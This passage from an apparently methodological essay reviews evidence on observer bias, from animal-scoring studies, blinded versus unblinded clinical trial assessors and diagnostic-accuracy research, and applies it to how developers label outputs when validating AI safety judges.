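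Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, found that about 18% of reported statistical results were wrong, often in the direction the researchers expected. This may be because researchers recheck disappointing numbers more often than welcome ones. A developer might do the same with labels by rechecking only those the judge disagreed with.

Despite these objections, it is reasonable to believe that an experimenter's expectations can influence people and animals, though less than the early studies suggested. Rosenthal's work gives much weaker support to the idea that expectation changes how someone reads a fixed item, and the best evidence for that idea comes from later experiments.

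### Scoring the same material under different beliefs

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) had veterinary students score the same video recordings twice, slightly modifying the second version so that the students would not recognise it. The team gave them correct information about the animals for one viewing and false information for the other. The animals' behaviour was identical both times, so any consistent difference in the scores had to come from how the students scored it.

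All three trials showed bias in the expected direction. Students recorded a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions among pigs when they believed the pigs had been bred for good social behaviour. They scored cattle as panting more when they thought the day was 5 °C hotter than it was. They also saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens that they believed came from an organic farm, and the size of this bias was related to their opinions about hen welfare on organic and conventional farms.

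Some of these students may have been reasoning sensibly. Cattle pant more in hot weather, so the temperature is useful information when a recording is hard to score. But scores influenced by the temperature are useless for testing whether heat causes panting. Similarly, a developer who knows that a judge is usually right may be making a good guess by agreeing with it on a doubtful output, but a label reached that way can't be used to check the judge.

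Essays resemble chatbot outputs more closely than animals do. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 experiments in which a total of 1,935 graders marked students' work after learning something irrelevant about the student, such as ethnic background, physical attractiveness or poor earlier results. This information shifted the grades by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. Suppose half of all graders would pass a particular essay. If grades follow a normal curve, about 36% of graders with unfavourable information about the student would pass it. The experiments did not require graders to have a personal stake.

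*An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024) analysed answers from 81 students who had received an email about a flock of pigeons. Half of the emails described the birds as near starvation and half as overfed. Every student then watched the same 62-second video, estimated the share of birds that were feeding, and counted the pecks of two birds of their choice. The emails had no clear effect on either measure. The two groups' estimates of the share feeding differed by only half a percentage point, even though the team had expected this to be the more subjective task.

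Keaney and colleagues did find a difference when they regrouped the students by the expectation they reported, which contradicted the email for 24 of the 81. Students who expected hungry birds counted about 11 pecks a minute, about four more than those who expected well-fed birds. The team treats this as observer bias. However, the students apparently reported their expectation after watching the video, so some who had seen a lot of pecking may have decided that they had expected it. Only the email was randomly assigned, so its null result is the stronger evidence.

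The students' choice of birds could also explain part of the difference. About 10% of the birds they chose never pecked, compared with 34% of a random sample from the same video. Expectation may have influenced which birds they watched more than how they counted. A labeller who must work through a fixed list of outputs cannot choose which ones to label.

### Comparing blind and non-blind studies

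Classroom exercises can't show how much expectation affects professional research. Holman and colleagues examined this by pairing similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one done blind and one not. They recorded the effect sizes without knowing which studies were blind. In 53 of 83 usable pairs, the non-blind study reported the larger effect. After allowing for the number of authors, non-blind effects were about 27% larger on average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

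Holman and colleagues also used software to search life science papers. Among 7,644 papers that printed exact p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, blind and non-blind studies did not differ detectably. In a larger set of 12,710 papers, non-blind studies had a higher share of significant results. Their estimate of about 1.2 extra significant results per paper looks too high, because they seem to have read a coefficient of 0.12 as a change in the share, when their type of model would normally give it in log-odds. On that scale, the difference is a few percentage points, or a fraction of one result per paper.

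The 27% figure can't be carried over to safety labels. Researchers who choose to work blind may be more careful in other ways, and the blind studies in these pairs also tended to have larger samples. Besides scoring with bias, unblinded researchers can treat the animals differently, drop inconvenient measurements, or stop collecting data once the result is significant. Holman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot prove causation, and cite three earlier studies in which blinding made no significant difference. Clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients give better evidence.

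The size of the gap also varies greatly with what researchers measure. Kardish and colleagues (2015) cite a study in which ratings of herbivore damage to woody plants were nearly 500% higher with unblinded methods. If the researchers could choose which plants to examine, some of that gap may reflect their choices, as with the pigeons.

### Applying the evidence to a developer's labels

Van Wilgenburg and Elgar list four conditions that make observer bias more likely: the thing being measured lacks a clear definition, it is hard to perceive, scoring it takes subjective judgement, and the observer has an interest in the outcome. Holman and colleagues add that the observer must expect a particular result. Text is easy to perceive, but all the other conditions can hold when a developer labels borderline outputs.

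Researchers in animal behaviour seem to agree that subjective methods and strong expectations reinforce each other as sources of bias. *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias* (Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey at a 2014 congress that asked them to rate how prone different research situations were to bias, from 1 to 10. The average was 3.0 for an objective method with no expectations, between 5 and 6 when only one of the two conditions was present, and 8.2 for a subjective method with strong expectations. These are opinions, and many respondents had just attended a talk and workshop on the subject. Respondents also thought bias affected their own results less than their peers', so a developer's assurance that they labelled objectively is weak evidence that they did.

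Ambiguity is the easiest condition to check because many papers report how often human labellers agreed with one another. *SciIntBench* reports high agreement, which leaves few doubtful items whose labels expectation could have shifted. Agreement was lower in *IndicSafe*, so expectation could have shifted more of its labels.

The number of borderline items limits how much expectation can change agreement. Suppose 20 of 200 outputs are borderline, and a neutral labeller would match the judge on ten of them. A developer who sided with the judge on all 20 would raise raw agreement by five percentage points. If the developer's bias were as strong as the bias in the grading experiments, the match rate on these items would rise from 50% to about 64%, adding roughly three matches, or 1.4 points. Kappa could change more if unsafe outputs were rare.

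The labeller's expectations also matter. A developer who has written a judge's prompt and studied the judge's mistakes can often guess its verdict on a particular output, even when that verdict is hidden. The *Bloom* team was in this position when it labelled 40 transcripts after refining the judge's set-up. If such guesses influence the labels, agreement with the judge rises. But if an annotator distrusts one of the chatbots and the judge doesn't know which chatbot wrote an answer, agreement may well fall. Observer bias can therefore make a metric look better or worse, though a developer's confidence in the judge will probably make it look better.

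The effect of a personal stake is harder to assess, because researchers with a stake usually make many decisions besides labelling. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) reviewed 63 studies of growth mindset interventions, which teach students that ability can improve. Authors with a financial incentive to report good results published significantly larger effects than other authors. The difference could have come from study design, analysis or the choice of what to publish, so it can't be attributed to biased measurement. A developer often has a direct incentive, since a poor agreement figure may make a judge unusable and delay everything that depends on it.

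These experiments differ from a developer's labelling in several ways that weaken the comparison. None of them involved people validating an automated metric they had built. The students and graders received information that pointed the same way for a whole group of items, whereas a developer who can't see the verdicts has to guess each one and will sometimes be wrong, which should make the developer's bias smaller. But a developer may have spent months on the judge and so have more to lose than a student in a class exercise, which could make the bias larger.

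Developers may also know the rubric better than anyone else and can reread an answer as often as they like, which should reduce careless mistakes but helps less when the rubric is unclear. A developer who worries about favouring the judge might also overcorrect and decide too many doubtful cases against it. Rosnow and Rosenthal note that researchers who try too hard to avoid bias can skew a study in the opposite direction.

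Expectation can lead a developer to side with the judge on borderline outputs, but so can a shared reading of the rubric, even if the developer expects no particular result.

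## Checking whether the labellers were blinded: evidence from clinical trials

Clinical trials give the most direct measurements of how much an observer's knowledge changes recorded results, because in some trials two people have rated the same patients, one knowing which treatment each patient had received and the other not. A trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care, and compares how the two groups fare. Recording a death takes little judgement, but someone has to decide whether a wound has healed or a patient's depression has lifted. That person, the outcome assessor, does much the same job as someone who labels a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe.

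### How trials blind outcome assessors

In a drug trial, researchers can often keep everyone from knowing who received the drug by giving the comparison group an identical-looking placebo. This rarely works for surgery or psychotherapy, because the surgeon or therapist knows what the patient received. Researchers call a trial open, or open-label, when at least some of the people involved know which treatment each patient received.

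Researchers can still blind the assessor in an open trial. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, suggest using someone who has no other part in the patient's care, or sending photographs or recordings to assessors elsewhere.

In cancer trials, doctors at each hospital, known as local investigators, judge whether their own patients' tumours have grown or shrunk, mostly from scans. Some trials also use central reviewers, who then make the same judgement away from the hospital, ideally without knowing the treatment. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US drug regulator recommends central review when a trial's main result depends on such judgements, and that its European counterpart also stresses its importance. Adjudication committees do a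 similar job for events such as suspected heart attacks, deciding whether each event meets the trial's definition. Their members are usually clinical experts who don't treat the trial's patients.

A blinded committee can still reach biased decisions if the person who prepares its files knows which treatment each patient received. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (2014) gives the example of an unblinded researcher who overstates or understates parts of an event when summarising it. The same could happen in a safety validation if a developer chose which passages of a long transcript the labellers read.

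Assessors can sometimes tell which treatment a patient received from the material they are rating. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) excluded trials in which this had clearly happened from *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, their review of trials with two sets of assessors. In some cases, for example, a ceramic material used only in the new treatment was visible on X-rays. They also cite a study in which researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, without making surgeons' ratings less reliable. A chatbot's answer can also reveal which model wrote it, by naming the company that made the model or through a recognisable style, so deleting the model's name from the labelling sheet may not be enough to blind the labellers.

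### How often open trials use blinded assessment

Kahan and colleagues read 258 trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. Of these, 152 were open, and 125 of the open trials had a main outcome that someone needed to assess. Only 33 of the 125, or 26%, reported that the assessment was blinded. Another 28 had unblinded assessment, and 64, just over half, didn't report whether it was blinded. In 22 trials, the report didn't state who the assessor was.

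The true share with blinded assessment may therefore have been well above 26%. The trials also appeared before a 2010 revision of the main reporting guideline, so reporting may have improved since. The review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinded assessors. These included all 18 trials whose main outcome was a rating by an assessor or clinician, but five of the 18 didn't explain how they kept the assessors blind. Assessors in such trials can easily learn which treatment a patient received, since the patient may mention the therapist.

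In the 2010 trials, researchers reported using blinding for 24% of ratings, such as a score for how breathless a patient was, and for 30% of instrument readings, such as blood pressure, even though the ratings needed it more. Blinding depended much more on who the assessor was. Researchers blinded assessment in 71% of open trials that used an independent assessor, 24% of those that relied on the patient's own doctor or carer, and 5% of those that relied on the patient.

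Kahan and colleagues call an assessor "independent" if they had no other involvement with the patients. Such a person could still work for the treatment's manufacturer, so this definition doesn't rule out a stake in the result. But separating the assessor from the rest of the trial makes blinding easier. The same probably holds for labelling, since an outsider is less likely than a developer to guess the judge's hidden verdicts.

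Kahan and colleagues sorted trials into blinded, unblinded and unclear, and notes on an AI safety validation can use the same categories. But the word "blinded" can be vague. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) call the medical term "double-blind" ambiguous, and Kahan and colleagues found one supposedly double-blind trial in which the doctors or carers knew the treatments. Similarly, a paper may describe its annotators as "blinded" because they couldn't see the model's name, even though they could see the judge's verdict.

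### Comparing assessors who rate the same patients

The easiest way to study blinding is to compare trials that used it with trials that didn't, but this comparison is confounded because the two groups also differ in other ways that affect their results. Moustgaard and colleagues found that trials with blinded assessors were more likely to have complete data. They were also more likely to have hidden the next patient's assignment from the staff enrolling patients, which stops staff from steering healthier patients towards one group. If trials with unblinded assessors report larger benefits, their weaknesses in other areas, such as missing data, could be the reason.

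Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing only trials that address the same medical question. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed only studies that did at least this. Two trials of the same drug can still differ in their patients and in how carefully researchers ran them.

Trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients avoid most of this confounding. Everything else in the trial stays the same, so a difference between the two sets of results must come from the assessments. This is analogous to keeping the outputs and a judge's verdicts fixed while changing only the labeller.

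Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials of this kind with usable data on a yes-or-no outcome, covering 4,391 patients. Most tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes, such as the severity of chest pain or whether an ulcer had healed, took a lot of judgement to assess. The team excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results.

Their measure is the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded. Dividing the odds in the treatment group by the odds in the comparison group gives the odds ratio, which is below 1 if the treatment helps. Suppose the two assessors in a trial of 200 patients recorded these results:

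| | Failures with treatment | Failures with comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessor | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.58 |
| Unblinded assessor | 14 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.38 |

The unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one is 0.65, so the unblinded assessor made the treatment look better. Across the 21 real trials, this ratio averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe as an average exaggeration of 36%. The unblinded assessors reported the larger benefit in 15 of the trials.

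The blinded and unblinded assessments also differed in ways other than blinding. In some trials, one assessor saw the patient and the other saw a photograph, or a nurse did one assessment and a doctor the other. The team checked for five such differences and found at least one in every trial. The differences had no clear effect on the result, but with only 21 trials the team could easily have missed an effect.

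### The rest of the series

The team applied the same method to other kinds of outcome. Their 2013 review covered scores on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) covered the time until something happened, such as a fracture healing or a disease getting worse. These trials use hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in the two groups. A 2025 update in the Journal of Clinical Epidemiology combined yes-or-no outcomes with scores. It identified 66 trials and used data from 43 of them for its main estimate.

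| Review | Outcome | Trials in the estimate | Unblinded result compared with blinded (95% interval) | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes or no | 21 | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 36% |
| 2013 | Score on a scale | 16 | Benefit larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) | 68% |
| 2014 | Time until an event | 7 | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | 27% |
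| 2025 | Yes or no, or a score | 43 | Ratio of odds ratios 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) | 29% |

The percentages in the last column depend partly on the size of the benefit and the choice of statistic, so they don't show that scores are about twice as vulnerable as yes-or-no outcomes. The 68% for scores is the extra 0.23 standard deviations divided by the average benefit that blinded assessors found, which was only 0.34. If they had found a benefit of 0.8, the same bias would have been an exaggeration of 29%. The 36% for yes-or-no outcomes fell to 22% when Hróbjartsson and colleagues used relative risks, which divide one group's failure rate by the other's.

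The 2025 update drew partly on trials from earlier reviews, so it isn't an independent confirmation. But its main estimate covers 7,055 patients, about 60% more than the 4,391 in the 2012 review, and still shows a bias. The estimated exaggeration is somewhat smaller than in the 2012 review, with an interval from 8% to 45%.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) found a lower figure in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. They pooled three studies that compared assessments within trials, covering 83 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and estimated a ratio of 0.86, an exaggeration of 14%. They rated this evidence as moderately certain, higher than any of the comparisons between trials.

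### How a few ratings can produce the bias

Such a bias can occur even when the two assessors rarely disagree. In the invented trial above, they disagree about only six of the 200 patients. Their raw agreement is 97% and their kappa is 0.92, which most papers would call almost perfect. The odds ratio is still exaggerated by 35%, because all six disagreements are in the same direction and concern the treatment group.

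The real trials followed this pattern, though with more noise. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated the smallest number of ratings that would have to change to remove the gap between blinded and unblinded results. The median was 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Most disagreements were presumably ordinary differences of opinion that largely cancelled out, leaving a small surplus in the treatment's favour.

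Researchers often cite a trial of multiple sclerosis treatments in which one treatment had a significant effect only when unblinded neurologists assessed the patients. The ratio of odds ratios in the 2012 review was 0.81, but changing the ratings of two of the 140 patients would have removed the difference. Two ratings could easily differ by chance, so the trial is weak evidence by itself. The case for observer bias depends on differences in the same direction appearing across many trials.

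The unblinded assessors in the 2012 review recorded 18% fewer failures in the comparison group than the blinded assessors did, and 35% fewer in the treatment group. They seem to have been optimistic about both groups, but more so about patients who had received the new treatment.

In AI safety validations, high agreement between a developer and a second labeller therefore doesn't rule out bias in the developer's labels. Similarly, the trial with the largest observer bias in the 2013 review used a scale on which raters normally agree closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters can apply a scale consistently and still skew their scores in close cases when they know which treatment a patient received.

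### Trials in which the bias ran the other way

Unblinded assessors can also favour the older treatment. One trial in the 2012 review compared a new tablet for an eye infection, cytomegalovirus retinitis, with an older intravenous form of essentially the same drug. The unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous form by a wide margin. They may have trusted a drip more than a tablet, though the trial doesn't show why.

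The 2014 review included four comparisons of this kind, with an average ratio of 1.33 in favour of the older treatment. The 27% in the table comes from the other seven trials. With all 11 combined, the ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.12, so the average bias was no longer clear. The 27% therefore depends on separating the retinitis trials. That was reasonable, because the team had already described the reversal in 2012 and a bias in either direction makes a trial less accurate. But 27% is an estimate for trials in which the assessors probably hoped the new treatment would do better, and a reader can't always tell which trials those are.

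In the 2012 review, the ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Chance explains some of this range, since many trials were small. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a particular trial, and advise against using their average ratio as a correction factor.

### Studies that found little or no effect

The largest study of blinding, MetaBLIND, found no average effect. Moustgaard and colleagues collected 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of the same medical question. Their analysis of assessor blinding covered 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials with subjective outcomes, and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). The team, which included Hróbjartsson, writes that the result surprised them.

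MetaBLIND compared different trials with one another, so confounding could have affected its results. Other weaknesses in unblinded trials would normally make the effect of blinding look larger than it is, and adjusting for several of them, one at a time, changed little. But Moustgaard and colleagues describe one way confounding could have hidden a bias. Trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad range of patients, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. The smaller benefits would offset any exaggeration by unblinded assessors.

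Misclassified trials are at least as likely an explanation. MetaBLIND generally counted a trial as unblinded if its report didn't mention blinding. Half of the open trials that Kahan and colleagues read gave no information about assessor blinding, so some of MetaBLIND's "unblinded" trials probably had blinded assessors, which would move the ratio towards 1. The team wanted to repeat the analysis using only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few.

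MetaBLIND's interval excludes the 0.64 from the 2012 review, so lack of precision can't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of study. But a ratio of 0.90, an average exaggeration of 10%, falls inside the intervals of MetaBLIND, of all the yes-or-no trials in the 2012 review, of the 2025 update and of the within-trial estimate by Pitre and colleagues. The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline results, although they cover different trials and needn't share one true value.

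Comparisons between trials also disagree. Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 such studies of assessor blinding and got a ratio of 0.82, but rated the evidence as low-certainty because few of them dealt with confounding. Their only adjusted estimate, 1.04, covers 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, so it appears to come from MetaBLIND.

Cancer trials challenge the larger estimates more seriously, since local and central reviewers assess the same patients. Funada and colleagues found 114 reports of open-label drug trials with usable results from both groups of reviewers. For progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.95 (interval 0.91 to 0.98), an exaggeration of about 5%. For the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, the ratio was 1.00.

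Part of the reason may be that cancer doctors usually measure tumours by published criteria, which hope is less likely to influence than a general impression of how a patient is doing. The cancer trials were also all drug trials, and the 2025 update found a larger bias in trials of other treatments. It also found a larger bias in industry-funded trials, but companies paid for 93% of the cancer trials, so industry funding clearly doesn't produce a large observer bias everywhere.

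Selective reporting makes the cancer result less reassuring. Of the trials that used both kinds of reviewer, only 62% reported both results for progression-free survival and 54% for response rate. Funada and colleagues sent the trials' authors 121 emails asking for the missing data and received 15 replies, only one of which contained enough information. If researchers were more likely to publish both results when the two agreed, the true gap is larger than 5%. It was also unclear in 37% of the trials whether the central reviewers were blinded, and comparing two unblinded reviewers would underestimate the bias.

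The 2012 review was less exposed to this problem. Only six of its 21 trials had published usable results from both assessors, and the team obtained the other trials' results from their authors and from the US regulator. Four trials had published papers mainly about observer bias. Those papers might have attracted attention because they found bias, but the four trials' results didn't differ significantly from the others.

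Estimates of side effects seem to be less sensitive to what the assessor knows. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials in groups with similar characteristics. The ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.00 overall and 1.01 for subjective harms. Estimates of harm did differ when the patients or the people treating them were unblinded. A patient who knows they are taking a drug may report a headache differently, and blinding the assessor would not remove that difference. This was again a comparison between trials, so confounding is possible, but the intervals for assessors were narrow, which makes a large average effect unlikely. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also mention a study of ten large heart trials in which blinded adjudication made little difference.

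### Whether subjectivity and personal involvement matter

There is only weak evidence that observer bias grows as outcomes become more subjective, as it should if the bias comes from judgement. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. The 2025 update, with about twice as many trials, found no significant relationship either. In MetaBLIND, the ratio moved slightly in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective.

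Subjectivity may still matter despite these findings. The reviews of assessors within trials contained few or no objective outcomes, so they compared subjective outcomes with very subjective ones. Researchers also scored subjectivity on rough scales. The small bias in cancer trials fits the idea that clear criteria help, although cancer trials differ from the others in several ways.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough guide to how much the assessor wanted the treatment to succeed. More involved assessors did not show significantly more bias, and the 2025 update found no relationship. Applied to developers' labels, this evidence supports hiding information from assessors much more strongly than it supports choosing assessors with no stake. But involvement is a poor measure of an assessor's hopes. A nurse who sees a patient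 every week may care much less about a new dressing than a consultant who invented it and sees the patient once.

Discussion among unblinded assessors might reduce bias. In the 2012 review, only one trial had unblinded assessors who reached their ratings by consensus. It tested maggot treatment for leg ulcers and showed no bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues don't know whether this was due to the consensus, chance or something else about the trial. Consensus seems less likely to help among colleagues who all hope for the same result.

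### Applying the trial evidence to a safety validation

The percentages from these trials don't transfer to AI safety validations, because a trial measures a difference between two groups of patients and a validation measures agreement between a judge and a labeller. If an assessor is equally generous to both groups, the estimated difference may barely change, but a labeller who is generous to every chatbot output will record fewer unsafe ones, which raises agreement with a lenient judge and lowers it with a strict one. A 36% exaggeration in an odds ratio therefore can't be used to determine whether a reported agreement of 90% should have been 88% or 70%.

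The finding about small numbers of ratings does apply here. In the earlier example, the judge and the human agreed on 90% of 200 outputs. Suppose expectation moves six labels, or 3%, towards the judge, so that the labeller marks three of the judge's false alarms as unsafe and three of the unsafe outputs it missed as safe. Raw agreement rises only to 93%, but kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.64 and recall from 60% to 75%. As in the trials, statistics that depend on a small number of events are the most sensitive. This is a bad case, because all six labels move in the judge's favour.

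Clinical trials are a closer match when people use human labels to compare AI systems. Labellers who can see which company's chatbot wrote each answer, as the labelling sheet for *IndicSafe* may have allowed, are like trial assessors who know which patients received the new treatment. If they prefer one chatbot, that preference can change the measured gap between the chatbots. Labellers knowing the judge's verdict is a different problem, more like one found in studies of diagnostic tests.

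Blinding is also easier when people label text than when they assess patients, because text stays the same between readings. A blinded labeller can see exactly what an unblinded one saw, without the photographs and second appointments that complicated the medical comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues argue that blinding assessors is a minor task compared with running a trial, and blinding people who label a spreadsheet of chatbot answers should be easier still. Researchers who let labellers see the model's name usually can't justify it by saying that blinding was impossible.

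Correcting the labels afterwards is much harder. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021), no analytical technique can reliably remove the bias once unblinded people have introduced it. Some trials blind the assessment of only a small share of patients and use the result as evidence that the other assessments are unbiased. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because such samples are too small to detect the bias. The same problem arises when a developer labels 200 outputs and a blinded colleague relabels 40 of them. If the developer's expectations had changed 3% of the labels, only about one of the changed labels would be among the 40, and nobody could distinguish it from an ordinary disagreement.

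## Checking whether the labellers saw the metric's verdict

Researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test in much the same way as developers validate a judge. They run the test on a group of patients and compare the results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a rapid antigen test compared with a laboratory culture. Few reference standards are perfect, but researchers normally treat them as correct and count every disagreement as the test's mistake. In a safety validation, the judge is the test and the human labels are the reference standard.

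The comparison is fair only if the test's result doesn't affect the reference standard or determine which patients receive it. Medical researchers have named the ways this can go wrong, and each has an equivalent when validating a judge.

| Bias | In a diagnostic study | In the validation of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Review bias | The person reading the reference standard knows the test result | The labeller sees the judge's verdict |
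| Incorporation bias | The test result helps to form the reference standard | The judge's verdict counts towards the final label |
| Partial verification | Only some patients receive the reference standard, and the test result affects which ones | People mainly label outputs that the judge flagged |
| Differential verification | Patients who test positive and negative receive different reference standards | A reviewer rechecks only the labels that differ from the judge's |

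### How each bias changes the figures

Review bias matters most when interpreting the reference standard takes judgement. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* (root-canal dentistry) warns that knowing a test's result can influence a subjective interpretation and so exaggerate the test's accuracy. A labeller who sees "unsafe" beside a borderline answer may look for a reason to agree. The annotator in *AuthTrace* was exposed to this bias because they marked "agree" or "disagree" on the judge's decisions.

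Incorporation bias can arise when developers settle disagreements between labellers by vote. Suppose two people label 200 outputs and disagree on 30. If the developer uses the judge's verdict as the deciding vote, the judge will match the final label on all 30. If it also matches 160 of the 170 labels the two people agreed on, its raw agreement is 95%. If a third person cast the deciding vote instead, the judge might match only 15 of the 30, and its raw agreement would be 87.5%.

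Partial verification especially distorts recall. In the earlier table of 200 outputs, the judge flagged 24, of which 12 were unsafe, and missed another eight unsafe ones. Suppose people label all 24 flagged outputs but only a quarter of the 176 that the judge passed. They can expect to find two of the eight missed violations, so recall appears to be 12 out of 14, or 86%, when it is really 60%. The share of safe outputs that the judge clears appears to be 78% instead of 93%. If the developer chose the 44 passed outputs at random, counting each of them four times corrects both figures. If people label only flagged outputs, nobody can calculate recall. The study of software workflows that labelled 50 passes and 50 failures also sampled by verdict, so its kappa describes the judge's agreement with people on that balanced sample, not on the mix of outputs it normally grades.

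The background document for *QUADAS-2*, a 2011 tool for assessing diagnostic studies, gives an example of differential verification. Researchers studying a blood test for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, scanned the patients who tested positive but only followed up the others to see whether they turned out to have had a clot. Follow-up can miss a clot, and the test's error is then counted as a correct negative. A similar problem arises if a senior reviewer rechecks only the outputs on which the labeller and the judge disagree. If there are only two possible labels, every label the reviewer changes raises agreement with the judge. Nobody rechecks the outputs on which the labeller and the judge made the same mistake.

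### What QUADAS-2 and STARD ask about blinding

Researchers who pool diagnostic studies use QUADAS-2 to rate each study's risk of bias. They answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a series of questions, including whether the people interpreting the reference standard did so without knowing the test result, and whether the people reading the test did so without knowing the reference standard's result. A "no" marks a possible bias but doesn't prove that one occurred. According to the QUADAS-2 background document, the risk depends on how subjective the reading is and which result came first.

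If the labellers finished before a judge ran, they cannot have seen its verdicts. This was presumably true of most of the datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues reused. If the judge ran first, the paper needs to explain what the labellers could see.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2015 version of STARD, a 30-item checklist for reporting diagnostic studies. The checklist doesn't require blinding, but it does require authors to state whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the test results and other clinical information. Authors should also include the table of test results against reference results and explain how they handled missing data. Such checklists seem to help only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included an average of 1.4 more items after the first version came out in 2003.

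Many diagnostic studies still do poorly on these questions. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (2024) gathered ratings for 308 studies of tests for blood clots. Only 39% had a low risk of bias in every area, and about a third had a high or unclear risk in the area covering the reference standard.

The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. One change is that reviewers rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of rating the whole study. This would suit papers about judges, which often report several agreement figures obtained in different ways.

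### Measured effects on diagnostic accuracy

Two large studies estimated how much these shortcomings change a test's apparent accuracy. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies the two counts of correct results and divides by the product of the two counts of errors. For the judge in the table of 200 outputs, it is (12 × 168) / (12 × 8), or 21. The relative diagnostic odds ratio divides the figure for studies with a shortcoming by the figure for studies without it. Above 1, the flawed studies report better accuracy. (In the treatment trials, exaggeration gave a ratio below 1.)

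Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) compared 184 studies of 218 tests in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They left out those that Lijmer and colleagues had used so that their result would be independent of the earlier one.

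| Shortcoming | Lijmer and colleagues (95% interval) | Rutjes and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unblinded reading | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| Test forms part of the reference standard | – | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8) |
| Only some results verified | No consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Different reference standards | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |

The evidence for review bias is weak. The interval in the older study only just reaches 1, but Rutjes and colleagues argue that the study's statistical method made such intervals too narrow by assuming that a shortcoming has the same effect everywhere. Their own interval includes both no effect and the older estimate of 1.3.

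The two figures for unblinded reading also measure different things. Lijmer and colleagues looked at studies in which people read the reference standard knowing the test result. Rutjes and colleagues compared studies that blinded both readings with studies that blinded one or neither, so the second group probably includes some that did blind the reading of the reference standard. Another 216 of the 487 studies didn't report blinding. Mixing up blinded and unblinded studies would tend to hide an effect, as it may have done in MetaBLIND. Both papers also compared different research projects, so confounding is possible.

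Partial verification may be worse than its row in the table indicates. In the example above, labelling only a quarter of the passed outputs raised recall from 60% to 86% but left the diagnostic odds ratio at 21, because the share of safe outputs cleared fell. Rutjes and colleagues give this offset as a possible reason they found no effect.

Reviews of the wider evidence have found stronger support for bias from incomplete verification than from unblinded reading. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004) found limited evidence on review bias, the kind that unblinded reading can cause, and a lack of evidence on incorporation bias. The update, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (Whiting and colleagues, 2013), found consistent evidence of bias from partial and differential verification, but still did not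 list review bias among the well-supported effects.

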